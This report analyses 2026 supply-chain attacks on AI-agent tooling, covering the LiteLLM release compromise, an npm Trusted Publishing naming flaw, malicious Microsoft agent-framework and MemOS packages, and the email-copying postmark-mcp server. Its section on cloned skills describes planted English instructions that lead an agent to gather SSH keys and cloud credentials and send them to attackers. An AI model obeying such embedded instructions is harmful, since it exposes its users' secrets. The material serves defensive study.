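On October 10, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the owner's token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub normally makes owners confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but this check doesn't apply to tokens from the command-line program.

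The attacker then used GitHub workflows to collect more credentials. A workflow is a file in a repository, so someone who can push a new branch can generally add a workflow and have GitHub run it with access to the repository's stored secrets. The attacker did this in several internal repositories and obtained command-line tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights. They also got into other internal systems, where they mostly looked for credentials for model providers.

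The security company Socket independently found traces of this stage. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) dates the workflows to October 10, 11 days before the release. The attacker therefore began stealing secrets on the day they obtained the owner's token. LiteLLM apparently didn't notice during those 11 days, although the workflows had run in its own repository.

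To publish the malware, the attacker had to change the releaser, the repository whose workflow builds and uploads LiteLLM. They first proposed a change that would make it fetch the package from a malicious repository, but couldn't get it past the releaser's strict rules about who could approve changes. They then used the owner's token to bypass and disable the rules, and pushed the change directly.

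The release still needed approval. Normally an authorized engineer starts a release, and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

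Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the device requirement anyway, and thinks the attacker used separate accounts to leave a less suspicious record. That seems right, but keeping the requirement would have forced the attacker to make one more conspicuous change. The extra change probably wouldn't have helped, since disabling the releaser's rules was already conspicuous and LiteLLM learned of the attack only after the malware was public. An audit log helps prevent a malicious release only if someone reads it, or it triggers an alert, before the release goes out.

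### Who was exposed, and for how long

The Korean post gives the most exact times for both kinds of download.

| Where | Available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Container registries | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 34 minutes |

LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00, about 80 minutes after publication. PyPI downloads stopped within half an hour. Stopping downloads of the container images took longer because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the registry.

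The number of installs is less certain. If people installed the newest version at the March rate of about 780 a minute, PyPI served roughly 81,000 copies. The comparison is reasonable because both attacks took place on a weekday at about the same hour, but LiteLLM's traffic may have changed since March, and more developers may now use lockfiles or cooldowns. Either safeguard would have kept version 1.107.0 off a machine that installed LiteLLM from PyPI, since the file was online for less than two hours.

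Container users had been safe in March, but in October the official images were malicious. The affected tags were the version number and three general ones, "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". LiteLLM moves the general tags to newer images as it releases them, so making version tags immutable did not protect people who used the general ones. A server set to download "latest" at each restart could have received the malware without anyone deciding to upgrade. Operators can avoid this by referring to an image by its hash, which identifies one exact image. LiteLLM says enterprise customers who ran its private release were unaffected.

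*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes an analysis of the malware by SafeDep, another security company. As in version 1.82.8 in March, a startup hook launched the malware. It collected SSH keys, cloud and build-system credentials, passwords saved in browsers and access tokens for AI coding tools. It also installed a backdoor.

The malware's most valuable target was probably the database of the LiteLLM proxy. A company that runs the proxy stores its credentials for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers there, so that its employees and programs don't each need their own. One infected server could expose every model account the company used. A thief can then run models at the victim's expense, so the theft could be a first step towards denial of wallet.

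The Korean post advises victims to delete the malicious files before using pip to install version 1.106.2, a clean release. Starting pip first would trigger the hook again. Victims also need to replace every credential the infected machine could reach, since reinstalling the package does not revoke those the attacker already has.

### Why the earlier hardening failed

Most of LiteLLM's earlier changes guarded against a repeat of the March theft. The October attacker had the same access as the organization's owner, so they could use or alter the new protections.

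| Change after March | What it was meant to prevent | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Publishing | Theft of a permanent PyPI credential | The attacker ran the workflow that PyPI accepted |
| Separate release repository | A test job reaching the means of publishing | The owner's token opened both repositories |
| Isolated scans and tests | A malicious scanner reading other jobs' secrets | The attacker added workflows of their own |
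| Signed container images | Someone passing off a fake image as LiteLLM's | The release system signed the malicious images |
| Immutable version tags | Someone replacing an image after publication | The attacker published a new version |

The separate repository also made provenance harder to check. When a project builds from the repository that holds its code, a reviewer can use an attestation to find the exact source. LiteLLM's releaser fetches the code from elsewhere during the build, so an attestation that lists the releaser and its revision doesn't necessarily identify the code in the package. A reviewer who could read the releaser's history might have noticed that it now fetched the package from an unfamiliar repository, but a routine check of the workflow's name would have passed.

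The easiest safeguard would have been to revoke the master key in May. If that had failed, a GitHub token with narrow permissions would have limited the attacker to the repositories the agents worked on. Neither measure involves signatures. Wang similarly concludes that any key that may have leaked should be replaced.

Zanki's later guide, *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (2026), covers protecting release systems from stolen credentials, including release approvals, revocation and Trusted Publishing. Someone with an owner's token can fairly be called an insider, and to stop them, a project needs at least one approval that the owner's account can't switch off. A registry could provide this by requiring a maintainer to confirm each release with a physical security key, outside GitHub. But releases would no longer be fully automatic, and LiteLLM had relaxed its own device requirement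 to release faster.

### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM first locked its public registries. Once it suspected that the attacker controlled GitHub accounts, it removed every member from its GitHub organization except one trusted account. It then began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no evidence the attacker had taken.

On October 23 LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its container images. Users had to get the new public key from GitHub, where an attacker had recently had full control, so careful users had reason to hesitate. A week later it published the key's fingerprint, a short code for checking that the key is the right one, and noted that GitHub now showed the commit containing the change as verified.

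Releases from version 1.111.0-dev.3 onward use keyless signing, which LiteLLM announced on November 15. Anyone who copied the stored key could have signed images on their own computer, even after losing access to LiteLLM's systems, and users would have accepted those images until they switched to a new public key. Keyless signing removes this risk because there is no lasting key to copy. Each signature also normally appears in Sigstore's public log, so maintainers can watch for ones they didn't expect.

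The command for checking container images in LiteLLM's December 4 release notes would probably not have stopped the October attack. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the command, which accepts an image if Sigstore issued the certificate to the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's releaser repository. In October the attacker changed that repository and used its release process. If the change was on the main branch, as seems likely, a keyless signature on the malicious image would have passed the check.

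On November 2, LiteLLM also announced a new release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, according to its list of posts. A slower schedule would reduce the pressure to relax approvals, and a version that changes rarely gives users less reason to install each new release immediately.

On November 12, LiteLLM opened a private registry for fixes to its most severe vulnerabilities. It argues that attackers can now use AI agents to work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw, so it will give organizations time to install each fix before making it public. An organization with access to the registry could install the most serious fixes early and still wait before taking ordinary releases, which partly answers the objection that cooldowns delay urgent patches. Users who rely on PyPI would not have that option.

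### The naming flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing

Trusted Publishing can also fail when nothing has been stolen. In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed SlugFest, a flaw in how npm linked packages to the workflows allowed to publish them. npm identified a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

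A repository's name on GitHub consists of the account's name and the project's name. If the owner deletes or renames the account, someone else may be able to register the old name. GitHub also gives each repository and account a number that it doesn't reuse, and its identity tokens contain both the names and the numbers. A registry that compares only the names can't distinguish the original repository from a new one with the same name.

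An attacker could therefore look for an npm package that still listed an abandoned repository as its trusted publisher, claim the repository's name, add a workflow with the expected file name and run it. GitHub would issue an accurate identity token for the new repository. Because the names matched, npm would let the attacker publish under the package's name. According to Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable to this attack.

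A provenance check based on names would also have passed, since the attestation would contain the repository name the user expected. Comparing the permanent numbers would have revealed the change of owner, but it would not have detected the LiteLLM attack, because that attacker used the real repository.

The 1,500 figure is the number of packages that someone could have hijacked, and most were probably small. Together they had accumulated about 10 million downloads, an average of fewer than 7,000 each. LiteLLM alone had more than 10 million in a week in March. If a small package reached many users as a dependency of a larger one, its download count would normally reflect that.

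Zorz reports that GitHub, which owns npm, says it has shipped fixes. A link between a package and a trusted publisher now expires after 48 hours if npm has not validated it, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). This gives an attacker much less time to find a link to an unused name and claim that name.

The fix arrived on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw. In July, GitHub had published *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026), which describes its recent work to make attacks on both services harder. While npm's maintainers were improving their defences against known methods, packages remained vulnerable to one that outsiders did not yet know about.

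Using data from dozens of organizations, Bloom also found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's machine, not counting transitive dependencies. Adebayo gives a rate of two to three direct installs a day for developer machines. That rate probably applies to each agent, since for a whole machine it would come to only 60 to 90 installs a month. Five agents at that rate would install 300 to 450 packages a month.

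Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages exposed by the flaw. That package was vulnerable to a takeover but didn't necessarily contain malware. Still, when an agent chooses and installs packages by itself, people may have no chance to notice that a project has been abandoned or that its repository has a new owner.

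## Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026: releases with no matching source

On November 17, 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package to PyPI. The attacker apparently bypassed Microsoft's release system, as TeamPCP had bypassed LiteLLM's in March, so the malicious versions differed from Microsoft's normal releases in ways that a simple program could have detected before installing them. The October attack on LiteLLM, by contrast, had gone through the project's own release system.

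### Two releases in 33 minutes

The attacker targeted the top-level package, which mainly installs the framework's core package and the standard integrations.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 12, 18:25 | Microsoft publishes version 1.26.0, which is clean |
| November 17, 20:35 | The attacker publishes 1.26.1 |
| November 17, 21:06 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.1 |
| November 17, 21:08 | The attacker publishes 1.26.2 |
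| November 17, 21:16 | PyPI quarantines 1.26.2 |

The publication times come from *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, Read's (2026) analysis for the security company Wiz. The quarantine times come from another security company, StepSecurity, according to *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The attacker published the second version two minutes after PyPI blocked the first, so they could evidently still publish under the project's name. Blocking a release doesn't revoke the credential or account used to upload it. The second version also put the malware in files with different names, so a victim who searched only for the first version's files would have missed these.

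The two versions were available for a total of about 39 minutes. Nobody has published a count of the installs. Read gives the package's normal traffic as about 41,000 downloads a week, or about 160 in 39 minutes. If 40–50% of those took the newest version, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, roughly 65 to 80 downloads were malicious. The true number could be higher, because the attack happened on a Tuesday afternoon in the United States, when more people than average were probably installing software.

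Either a one-day cooldown or a lockfile made before the attack would have kept both versions out. The case also helps answer the objection that cooldowns work only if somebody else gets infected first. Endor Labs, which scans packages for malware, reports in *agent-framework compromised* that it detected each version within three minutes of publication. But 1.26.1 stayed online for about another 28 minutes, and a cooldown would have protected users during that time.

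### What the malware collected

Both versions used a startup hook, so the malware ran whenever Python started. They still required the genuine core package, so agents kept working normally and their owners had no reason to look for a problem. The attacker also named the files and functions to look like ordinary diagnostics.

The malware searched for environment variables whose names contained words such as "SECRET", "KEY", "AZURE" or "OPENAI". On Linux, it also searched the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes. Giving each Python project its own set of packages, as developers often do, would not have protected credentials in other programs the same user was running.

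Version 1.26.1 also read up to 60 credential files, and 1.26.2 raised the limit to 80. The files included settings for Microsoft's Azure cloud service and credentials for Git, Docker, npm and the AI model site Hugging Face. According to Cornelißen, analysts found no backdoor and no way for the malware to download more programs. It was therefore fairly simple to remove.

Build machines were the most valuable targets. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* explains that a build that installed either version gave the malware access to everything the job could reach. The malware also used the job's identity to request new credentials.

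### How a build job's identity can open a cloud account

A build job that deploys software to Azure needs permission to make changes there. Storing a permanent Azure credential in the build system would be risky, so many teams let the job prove its identity each time it runs. This works as in Trusted Publishing, with Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, in place of PyPI. An administrator configures Entra ID to trust a particular GitHub workflow and grants that workflow certain permissions in Azure. When a program in the job presents an identity token from GitHub, Entra ID returns an access token with those permissions.

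When a program requests an identity token, GitHub confirms which job the request came from, but not which program in that job made it. A malicious package running in the job can therefore request the same token as the legitimate deployment program. Version 1.26.2 did this in any GitHub workflow that had permission to request identity tokens. Both versions tried to do the same in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service.

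The short life of these credentials mainly protects against someone who finds an old one, and helps much less against malware running while the credential is valid. An attacker who exchanges a stolen identity token quickly enough gets an access token, and Cornelißen, citing Wiz, reports that stolen Azure access tokens can work for up to 24 hours. Removing the workflow from Entra ID's trusted list doesn't cancel access tokens already issued. If the access token has broad permissions, the attacker can use it to copy stored secrets or create an account that will outlast it.

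On machines hosted in Azure, the malware could skip the exchange. Azure can give a machine a managed identity, which lets programs on it obtain access tokens from a local address without a password. The malware requested tokens for 12 services, including file storage, Azure's AI services and Key Vault, where companies keep other credentials.

Some of these attempts would have failed. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that the security company JFrog found the request to Azure DevOps was malformed. StepSecurity had not confirmed that any service issued a credential to the malware. But the malware could steal the Azure DevOps job's existing access token if the build had placed it in an environment variable.

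Teams can reduce this risk by separating installation and testing from deployment. If only the deployment job can request identity tokens, and it installs only packages fixed by a lockfile, a newly published malicious package can't use the team's cloud identity.

### At most 50 requests

The malware sent its results to webhook.site, a free service that developers use to inspect web requests. An address there that isn't tied to an account accepts at most 100 requests and expires after seven days. Read confirmed that the attacker's address was of this kind and had captured no more than 50 requests.

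The 50 requests may have come from fewer than 50 victims. One machine could send several, because the malware ran again when Python was restarted, and researchers testing the malware may have sent some. Other victims' data may never have arrived, since JFrog found the address returning "too many requests" errors and the malware didn't retry failed deliveries.

Even one request could do great damage, because each contained everything the malware had found on a machine. If that included a credential for publishing a popular package, the theft could expose far more people than the original attack did. In March, TeamPCP needed only one stolen credential to publish malware under LiteLLM's name.

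People other than the attacker may have been able to read the data. The malware compressed and encoded it but did not encrypt it beyond the normal protection of a web connection. Anyone who analysed the malware could find the collection address, and webhook.site generally lets people who know an address view what it has received. Victims therefore have reason to replace their credentials even if they think this attacker was careless.

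### The durabletask theft and the unknown cause

Attackers had already compromised another Microsoft package, durabletask, in May. It is a Python library for running multi-step tasks in Azure and has more than 400,000 downloads a month. *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that attackers uploaded three malicious versions within 35 minutes on May 19.

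Microsoft's build system normally published durabletask after someone added a version tag to the source repository, using a permanent PyPI credential stored on GitHub. On May 19 nobody added a tag and the build system didn't run, so Kurmi concludes that the attackers had stolen either a publishing credential or a maintainer's account. Wiz says they stole a credential.

The durabletask malware was far more elaborate than the November malware. It ran only on Linux, when a program imported the package. It took credentials from three cloud providers, password managers and the settings of AI coding tools, then encrypted them so only the attackers could read them. It could also copy itself to other machines through Amazon's cloud management service and Kubernetes. On systems that appeared to be in Israel or Iran, it had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file. One of its web domains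 belonged to TeamPCP.

Kurmi's claim that Trusted Publishing would have prevented the direct uploads seems too strong. A project that adopts it can delete its permanent credentials, but any that nobody deletes can still work, and someone who takes over a maintainer's account may be able to create a new one.

On June 5, someone used the same contributor account to add malware to a related Microsoft repository on GitHub. The malware ran when a developer opened the repository in one of several coding tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Either Microsoft had not replaced all the stolen credentials after the May attack, or attackers had stolen them again. Hours after the June attack, 73 Microsoft repositories went offline within 105 seconds. StepSecurity attributes this to GitHub's automated abuse detection, while 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*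 reports that Microsoft shut them down.

Wiz has not linked the durabletask and agent-framework attacks. The two pieces of malware have little in common. Both attacks involved publishing releases outside the normal build process, but anyone with a stolen PyPI credential could do that.

There are two unconfirmed theories about the November attack. StepSecurity reported that a new maintainer account joined the project on PyPI shortly before the uploads. The Register, a technology news site, suggested that someone had gained access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organization. Microsoft told The Register that it had made some repositories private while it investigated malicious content. According to KBY Technologies, Microsoft had not said by November 22 how the attacker was able to publish. On November 25, Taylor apologized in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*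 (2026) for the repository's temporary unavailability and called it a necessary precaution.

### Checks that a program could have run

According to Read, version 1.26.1 departed from Microsoft's usual practice in three ways. The new startup hook was a fourth warning sign. The durabletask attack shows how well checking for each sign would work on another package.

| Check before installing | Version 1.26.1 | Malicious durabletask versions |
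|---|---|---|
| Does the source repository have a tag for this version? | No | No |
| Did the project publish a source archive with the wheel? | No | Yes |
| Did the core package move to the same version? | No, it stayed at 1.26.0 | Not applicable |
| Is the package free of new startup hooks? | No | Yes |

A program could answer the first three questions from PyPI's public list of files and requirements and GitHub's list of tags, without downloading the package. To answer the fourth, it could open the wheel as an ordinary archive without running its code.

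The missing tag is the most useful sign because it appeared in both attacks; LiteLLM's malicious March versions also had no matching release on GitHub. The missing source archive is weaker evidence, since an attacker can upload one, as the durabletask attackers did. Checking the core package's version works well for agent-framework, but other projects would each need their own rule.

A tag shows only that source code for a version exists, not that anyone built the package from it. A stronger check is to download the source at that tag and compare it with the contents of the wheel. In a package written entirely in Python, most files in the wheel should be exact copies, so an added or altered file is easy to spot. Compiled code is harder to compare, because the same source can produce different files on different machines.

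If there is no tag, comparing the wheel with the previous release can still help. Cornelißen reports that Aikido found signs that the attacker had unpacked a genuine agent-framework wheel, added files by hand and repacked it. A comparison with version 1.26.0 would therefore have shown the malware among very few other changes.

Comparing a package's contents with its public source could also catch some attacks that a signature check would miss. In October, an attacker changed LiteLLM's release system to fetch code from a malicious repository, so the signed package probably didn't match the public source. But an attacker with enough access could put the malware in the public source too, and the two would match.

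Checks against a repository also stop working when the repository is unavailable. Microsoft's repository returned an error from November 17, so after that a tag check would have failed even for clean versions. A cautiously designed program would block new installs until the repository was available again, which is inconvenient but safe.

A policy requiring an attestation from Microsoft's release workflow would have enforced the principle behind the first check, because a file uploaded directly to PyPI would have had no valid attestation. The policy wouldn't by itself require a source archive or a matching core version, but the lack of a valid attestation would have been enough to reject the file.

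Installers evidently did not enforce such a policy by default, since ordinary install commands accepted both malicious versions. Requiring attestations for every package would block many legitimate projects that don't publish them. An installer could instead reject a release without attestations only if the project's earlier releases had them. That rule would protect agent-framework users if Microsoft's normal releases had attestations, but it probably wouldn't have helped with durabletask, which was still published with a permanent credential.

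## MemOS, postmark-mcp and cloned skills: malicious code run by the agent's own functions

The malware in Microsoft's agent-framework package ran as soon as Python started. Attackers can instead make malicious code run when an agent performs a routine task, such as recalling a memory, sending an email or following a skill. A security tool that installs the component and monitors its behavior may then detect nothing. Some attackers also publish a harmless component first and add malicious code once people trust it.

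### Malware that ran at every memory recall

MemOS, a free memory framework for AI agents made by the company MemTensor, has about 11,500 stars on GitHub. 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, reports that malicious versions of two MemTensor packages appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on September 23, 2026. One was a plugin that connects MemOS to OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, and the other was the Python library.

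| Package | Malicious versions | Last version before the attack | When the malware ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| @memtensor/memos-cloud-openclaw-plugin (npm) | 0.1.21, 0.1.23, 0.1.25 | 0.1.20 | When the agent's gateway started, and at each memory recall |
| MemoryOS (PyPI) | 2.0.34 | 2.0.33 | When a program imported the library |

The plugin normally looks up relevant memories before the agent handles a prompt and stores new ones afterwards. In the malicious versions, each lookup also launched a hidden program called sckit. The plugin passed sckit the agent's environment variables and the text of the user's prompt, according to a StepSecurity analysis quoted in The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026).

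Prompts can contain confidential documents, customers' details and passwords that a thief wouldn't find in any credential file. The prompts may not have left the victims' machines, since the published lists of what sckit collected include only credentials. But sckit searched environment variables for anything that looked like a secret, and the plugin passed each prompt in an environment variable, so sckit could probably have collected a password in a prompt.

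The program had versions for Windows, Linux and macOS. It looked for credentials for npm, PyPI, GitHub, Amazon's cloud, Hugging Face and several other services, and sent what it found to the attackers' server.

Neither package used an installation script. npm's option for refusing such scripts therefore gave no protection, and a scanner that checked only those scripts could have missed the malware (Antipov, 2026, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*). In the Python library, the attacker put the trigger in the function that sets up logging, a routine task that few reviewers would examine closely.

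### How the attacker published the MemOS malware

According to 林, the attacker used the account of a maintainer, leason1974, to put malicious code into MemTensor's GitHub repository. Nobody has confirmed how the attacker gained write access, so the account's owner may also be a victim.

According to SafeDep's reconstruction, which Antipov summarizes, the attacker next changed MemTensor's release workflows so that they leaked the npm and PyPI publishing credentials just before a release. To get the npm credential, the attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived branches. For the PyPI credential, they used unsigned commits outside the main branch. A maintainer who reviewed only the main branch would have seen neither change.

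If MemTensor had used Trusted Publishing and deleted its permanent credentials, the workflows could not have leaked them. However, someone who can change a release workflow may still be able to publish through it, as the October attacker did with LiteLLM. Allowing only workflows on the main branch to publish would have blocked the methods SafeDep describes, as long as the attacker couldn't change that rule or the main branch.

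Clean npm versions 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 came out between the malicious ones. 林 suggests this was because the attacker was testing and refining the malware. MemTensor may also have published the clean versions to replace the malicious ones.

Zanki (2026) published a warning about the attack, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, at 09:16 UTC, less than three and a half hours after the period in which the malicious versions appeared. PyPI quarantined MemoryOS that day, but the malicious npm versions were still available when The Hacker News reported on them. npm had removed them by September 28.

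A one-day cooldown would have blocked LiteLLM's malicious releases, but here it might have expired while version 0.1.25 was still available on npm. People who rely on a short cooldown therefore also need a scanner that blocks packages researchers have already reported.

### Built to spread, but not seen spreading

Several reports call sckit a worm. It had the code it needed to spread, including a function named recursivePublish. It could raise a package's version number, publish the new version to npm and upload packages to PyPI. It also contained a template for a GitHub workflow that would run the malware after every change to a repository. With a stolen publishing credential, it could have added itself to a victim's own packages.

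Nobody has reported that sckit spread to other packages. Aikido searched public repositories for the workflow and for the small programs that sckit would have added to other packages, and found none, according to Antipov. That search can't rule out infections in private repositories. By September 28, researchers had confirmed only the two MemTensor packages. In March, by contrast, TeamPCP's worm was already republishing other people's npm packages.

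The attackers could also send signed tasks to sckit from their server, so they may have intended to start the spread later. Victims therefore need to replace their credentials and also check their repositories for unfamiliar workflows.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, maintains an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send email through the service. In September 2025, a developer using the name phanpak published a copy of that server on npm under the official project's name, postmark-mcp.

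Koi Security, which first analysed the package, found that its first 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly sent the developer a copy of every email by BCC.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email an invoice. The model calls the server's email tool with the customer's address and the text. The server adds the hidden recipient and passes the message to Postmark, which delivers both copies. The agent then correctly tells the user that it sent the email. The model cannot detect the theft because the server adds the recipient after the model makes its request.

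A firewall probably wouldn't have helped either, because the server has to contact Postmark to do its job, and the stolen copy travelled through Postmark with the original. The best evidence was in the victim's own email log, which Paubox advised users to search for copies sent to the developer's address. The stolen emails could have included password reset links, which the developer could have used to take over other accounts before the links expired.

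Accounts differ on how long the package was harmless before it turned malicious. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates the malicious update to September 17. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* says the package first appeared two days earlier. Koi describes a tool that developers recommended to one another and used every day, which suggests a longer history.

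The download figures fit the shorter history. The Stack reports 1,500 downloads a week, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports a total of 1,643 before npm removed the package, or about eight days of downloads at that rate. If the package was that new, users probably trusted it more for its copied name and code than for its 15 harmless versions. The malicious version would also have been available for most of a week, longer than a three-day cooldown.

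### How many people postmark-mcp affected

Koi estimated that the malicious version reached about 300 organizations and copied 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, assuming that about 20% of downloaders were actively using the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* puts the number of downloaders at 15,000, but 20% of that would be 3,000 organizations. The intended figure was almost certainly 1,500, the weekly download count, since 20% of that is 300. For 300 organizations, the email estimate works out to 10 to 50 emails a day each.

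These numbers are guesses about use, based on downloads. Downloads are as poor a measure of victims here as they were for LiteLLM, because registry mirrors and security scanners also fetch new releases automatically, and 16 versions in quick succession would have attracted many such downloads. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* says the true scope is unknown and may have been smaller.

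According to Paubox, Postmark said that it had no affiliation with the npm package and that its own services were secure and unaffected. That is consistent with Koi's findings. The developer did not need to break into Postmark because the victims had given the malicious server permission to send email on their behalf.

The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer. Installed copies kept working, so users had to delete them and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

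A lockfile that pinned version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code until the next update. A user who compared the two versions then would easily have found the added line. A provenance check that accepted only builds from Postmark's own repository would have rejected every version, including the harmless ones. But the user would have had to look up the official repository to set up that check, and might then have noticed that the package was not Postmark's.

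### Popular skills that changed after people installed them

In August 2026, the security research group Zenity Labs described a similar campaign on skills.sh, a public registry that the cloud company Vercel runs for agent skills. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. They left the copies harmless until many people had installed them, then added malicious instructions.

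The new instructions told the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets, package them with details of the machine, and send them to the attackers. The agent would do this with the same file and network access it used for legitimate tasks. A scanner that looks for malicious code could miss such a skill, because the harmful part can be a few sentences of ordinary English. The theft could fail if the model refused to follow the instructions, or if the agent had to ask its user before reading a credential file.

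Zenity found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour. About 30% of the dangerous skills it identified used Claude Code and OpenClaw to install malware. Attackers also had hundreds of empty packages, which Zenity believes they were keeping for future attacks. Attackers can also use skills for less direct harm, such as steering a coding agent towards a malicious package or wasting its tokens.

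One family of malicious skills had more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar notes that this figure does not count unique users, and Zenity could not say how many people it represented. A person who installs several of the skills, or reinstalls one on a new machine, adds to the total each time. Attackers can also install their own skill repeatedly to make it look popular.

The figure is even harder to interpret because many of the installs took place while the skills were harmless. An install usually copies the skill's files to the user's machine, so users who never updated their copy would have kept the harmless version. Even a malicious copy does nothing until an agent loads it and follows its instructions. But a single install may reach a whole team if a developer saves the skill in a shared repository.

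The count is therefore poor evidence of how many people lost credentials. The attackers waited because a high count made the skill look more trustworthy to people considering installing it. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported, but as with postmark-mcp, users still had to delete their own copies.

### What skills depend on

A user who reads a skill carefully may still miss a danger in something it depends on. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, measured how often this could happen. They started with SkillsMP, a registry that indexes public skill files on GitHub. It listed 1,640,440 skills on June 6, 2026, and they were able to download 1,434,046 of them.

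Skills have no standard way to declare their dependencies. Only 1.40% had a field for them, and 20.12% gave a version number. Dependencies may instead appear as written instructions for the agent to install a package, use another skill or connect to an MCP server.

Jia and colleagues built a program to find such references. It searches each skill's header, instructions and scripts for possible dependencies, then uses the surrounding text to separate real requirements from examples. It sorts the requirements into skills, packages and outside services, and repeats the process for every skill and package it finds, but not for outside services.

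To test the program, two researchers independently marked the dependencies in 500 skills and agreed on nearly all of them. The program found 98% of the marked dependencies, and 92% of the dependencies it reported were correct. DeepSeek-v4-pro, a language model given the same job, found 55%. Conventional tools for listing a project's components found at most 18%, largely because they don't look for skills or services. The researchers chose the 500 skills to include many dependencies, but most skills have none, and the program may make more false matches among those.

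Across the whole collection, 36.60% of skills directly depended on something else. Services were the most common dependency (22.25% of skills), followed by packages (15.48%) and other skills (8.92%).

Most of these skills brought in few dependencies beyond the ones they named. The median ratio of indirect to direct dependencies was 0.5, but for the top 1% it was at least 130. In the most striking example, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 named three other skills and no packages. Those three skills and their own dependencies led to 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages.

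Many packages are therefore invisible to someone who reads only the skill they are installing. Of the links the researchers found between skills and packages, 71.87% for npm and 73.33% for PyPI came through another skill. For example, 1,495 skills directly required rimraf, an npm package for deleting files, and another 5,160 inherited it through other skills.

A skill's name is also a poor guide to its contents. Of the skills, 58.73% shared a name with at least one other, and nearly all of those had different contents. The clones on skills.sh would not have looked unusual in such a collection.

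### How far a dangerous skill can reach

Jia and colleagues then searched for known malicious skills and for suspicious patterns, such as commands that download a program and run it immediately. They counted how many skills reached each one and how many did so only through a dependency.

| What the skill contained or depended on | Skills affected | Only through a dependency |
|---|---|---|
| A skill publicly reported as malicious | 194 | 26 (13%) |
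| Download and execution of remote code | 6,097 | 3,888 (64%) |
| Other dangerous code patterns | 3,342 | 2,621 (78%) |
| Prompt injection | 1,413 | 913 (65%) |
| Sending credentials elsewhere | 1,189 | 812 (68%) |
| Persistence or backdoor commands | 454 | 273 (60%) |
| Exposed secrets | 577 | 377 (65%) |

The first row is the strongest evidence of danger, but it covers only about one skill in 7,400, and in most of those cases a reader could have found the problem in the skill itself. The other rows count matches to text patterns that legitimate skills can also contain. For example, many legitimate programs have users install them with a command that downloads and runs a script. The high percentages are still a good reason to check dependencies, because a reviewer who read only the top-level skill would have missed most of the matches.

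The same caution applies to packages. Attackers had previously compromised axios, a JavaScript library, and 98.01% of the skills that depended on it did so indirectly, through another dependency. Most axios releases are harmless, so the danger is mainly to skills that don't specify an exact version.

The researchers found copies of clawhub1, a known malicious skill, in a repository whose other skills could lead an agent to them. They reported this to the developers. Deleting a malicious skill from a registry does not remove the copies that other people have saved in their own repositories.

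The study measures what an agent could reach, which is more than it would normally use. An agent may never follow a reference to another skill, and the user's task may not require it. The snapshot also can't show which harmless skills will later become malicious.

### What a lockfile leaves out

A lockfile doesn't normally cover the text of a skill or anything an agent later fetches by following the skill's instructions. The material a skill points to can therefore become malicious while the skill's own file stays unchanged.

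skills.sh's *openclaw-memx-memory-plugin* (2026) reproduces an audit by the security company Snyk of a skill with this weakness. The skill downloads a memory plugin from GitHub and installs it in OpenClaw. It also turns on a setting that allows the plugin to add text to the agent's prompts. Anyone who controls the GitHub repository can therefore change both the code on the user's machine and part of what the model reads. The audit warns about this power but doesn't identify any malware in the repository.

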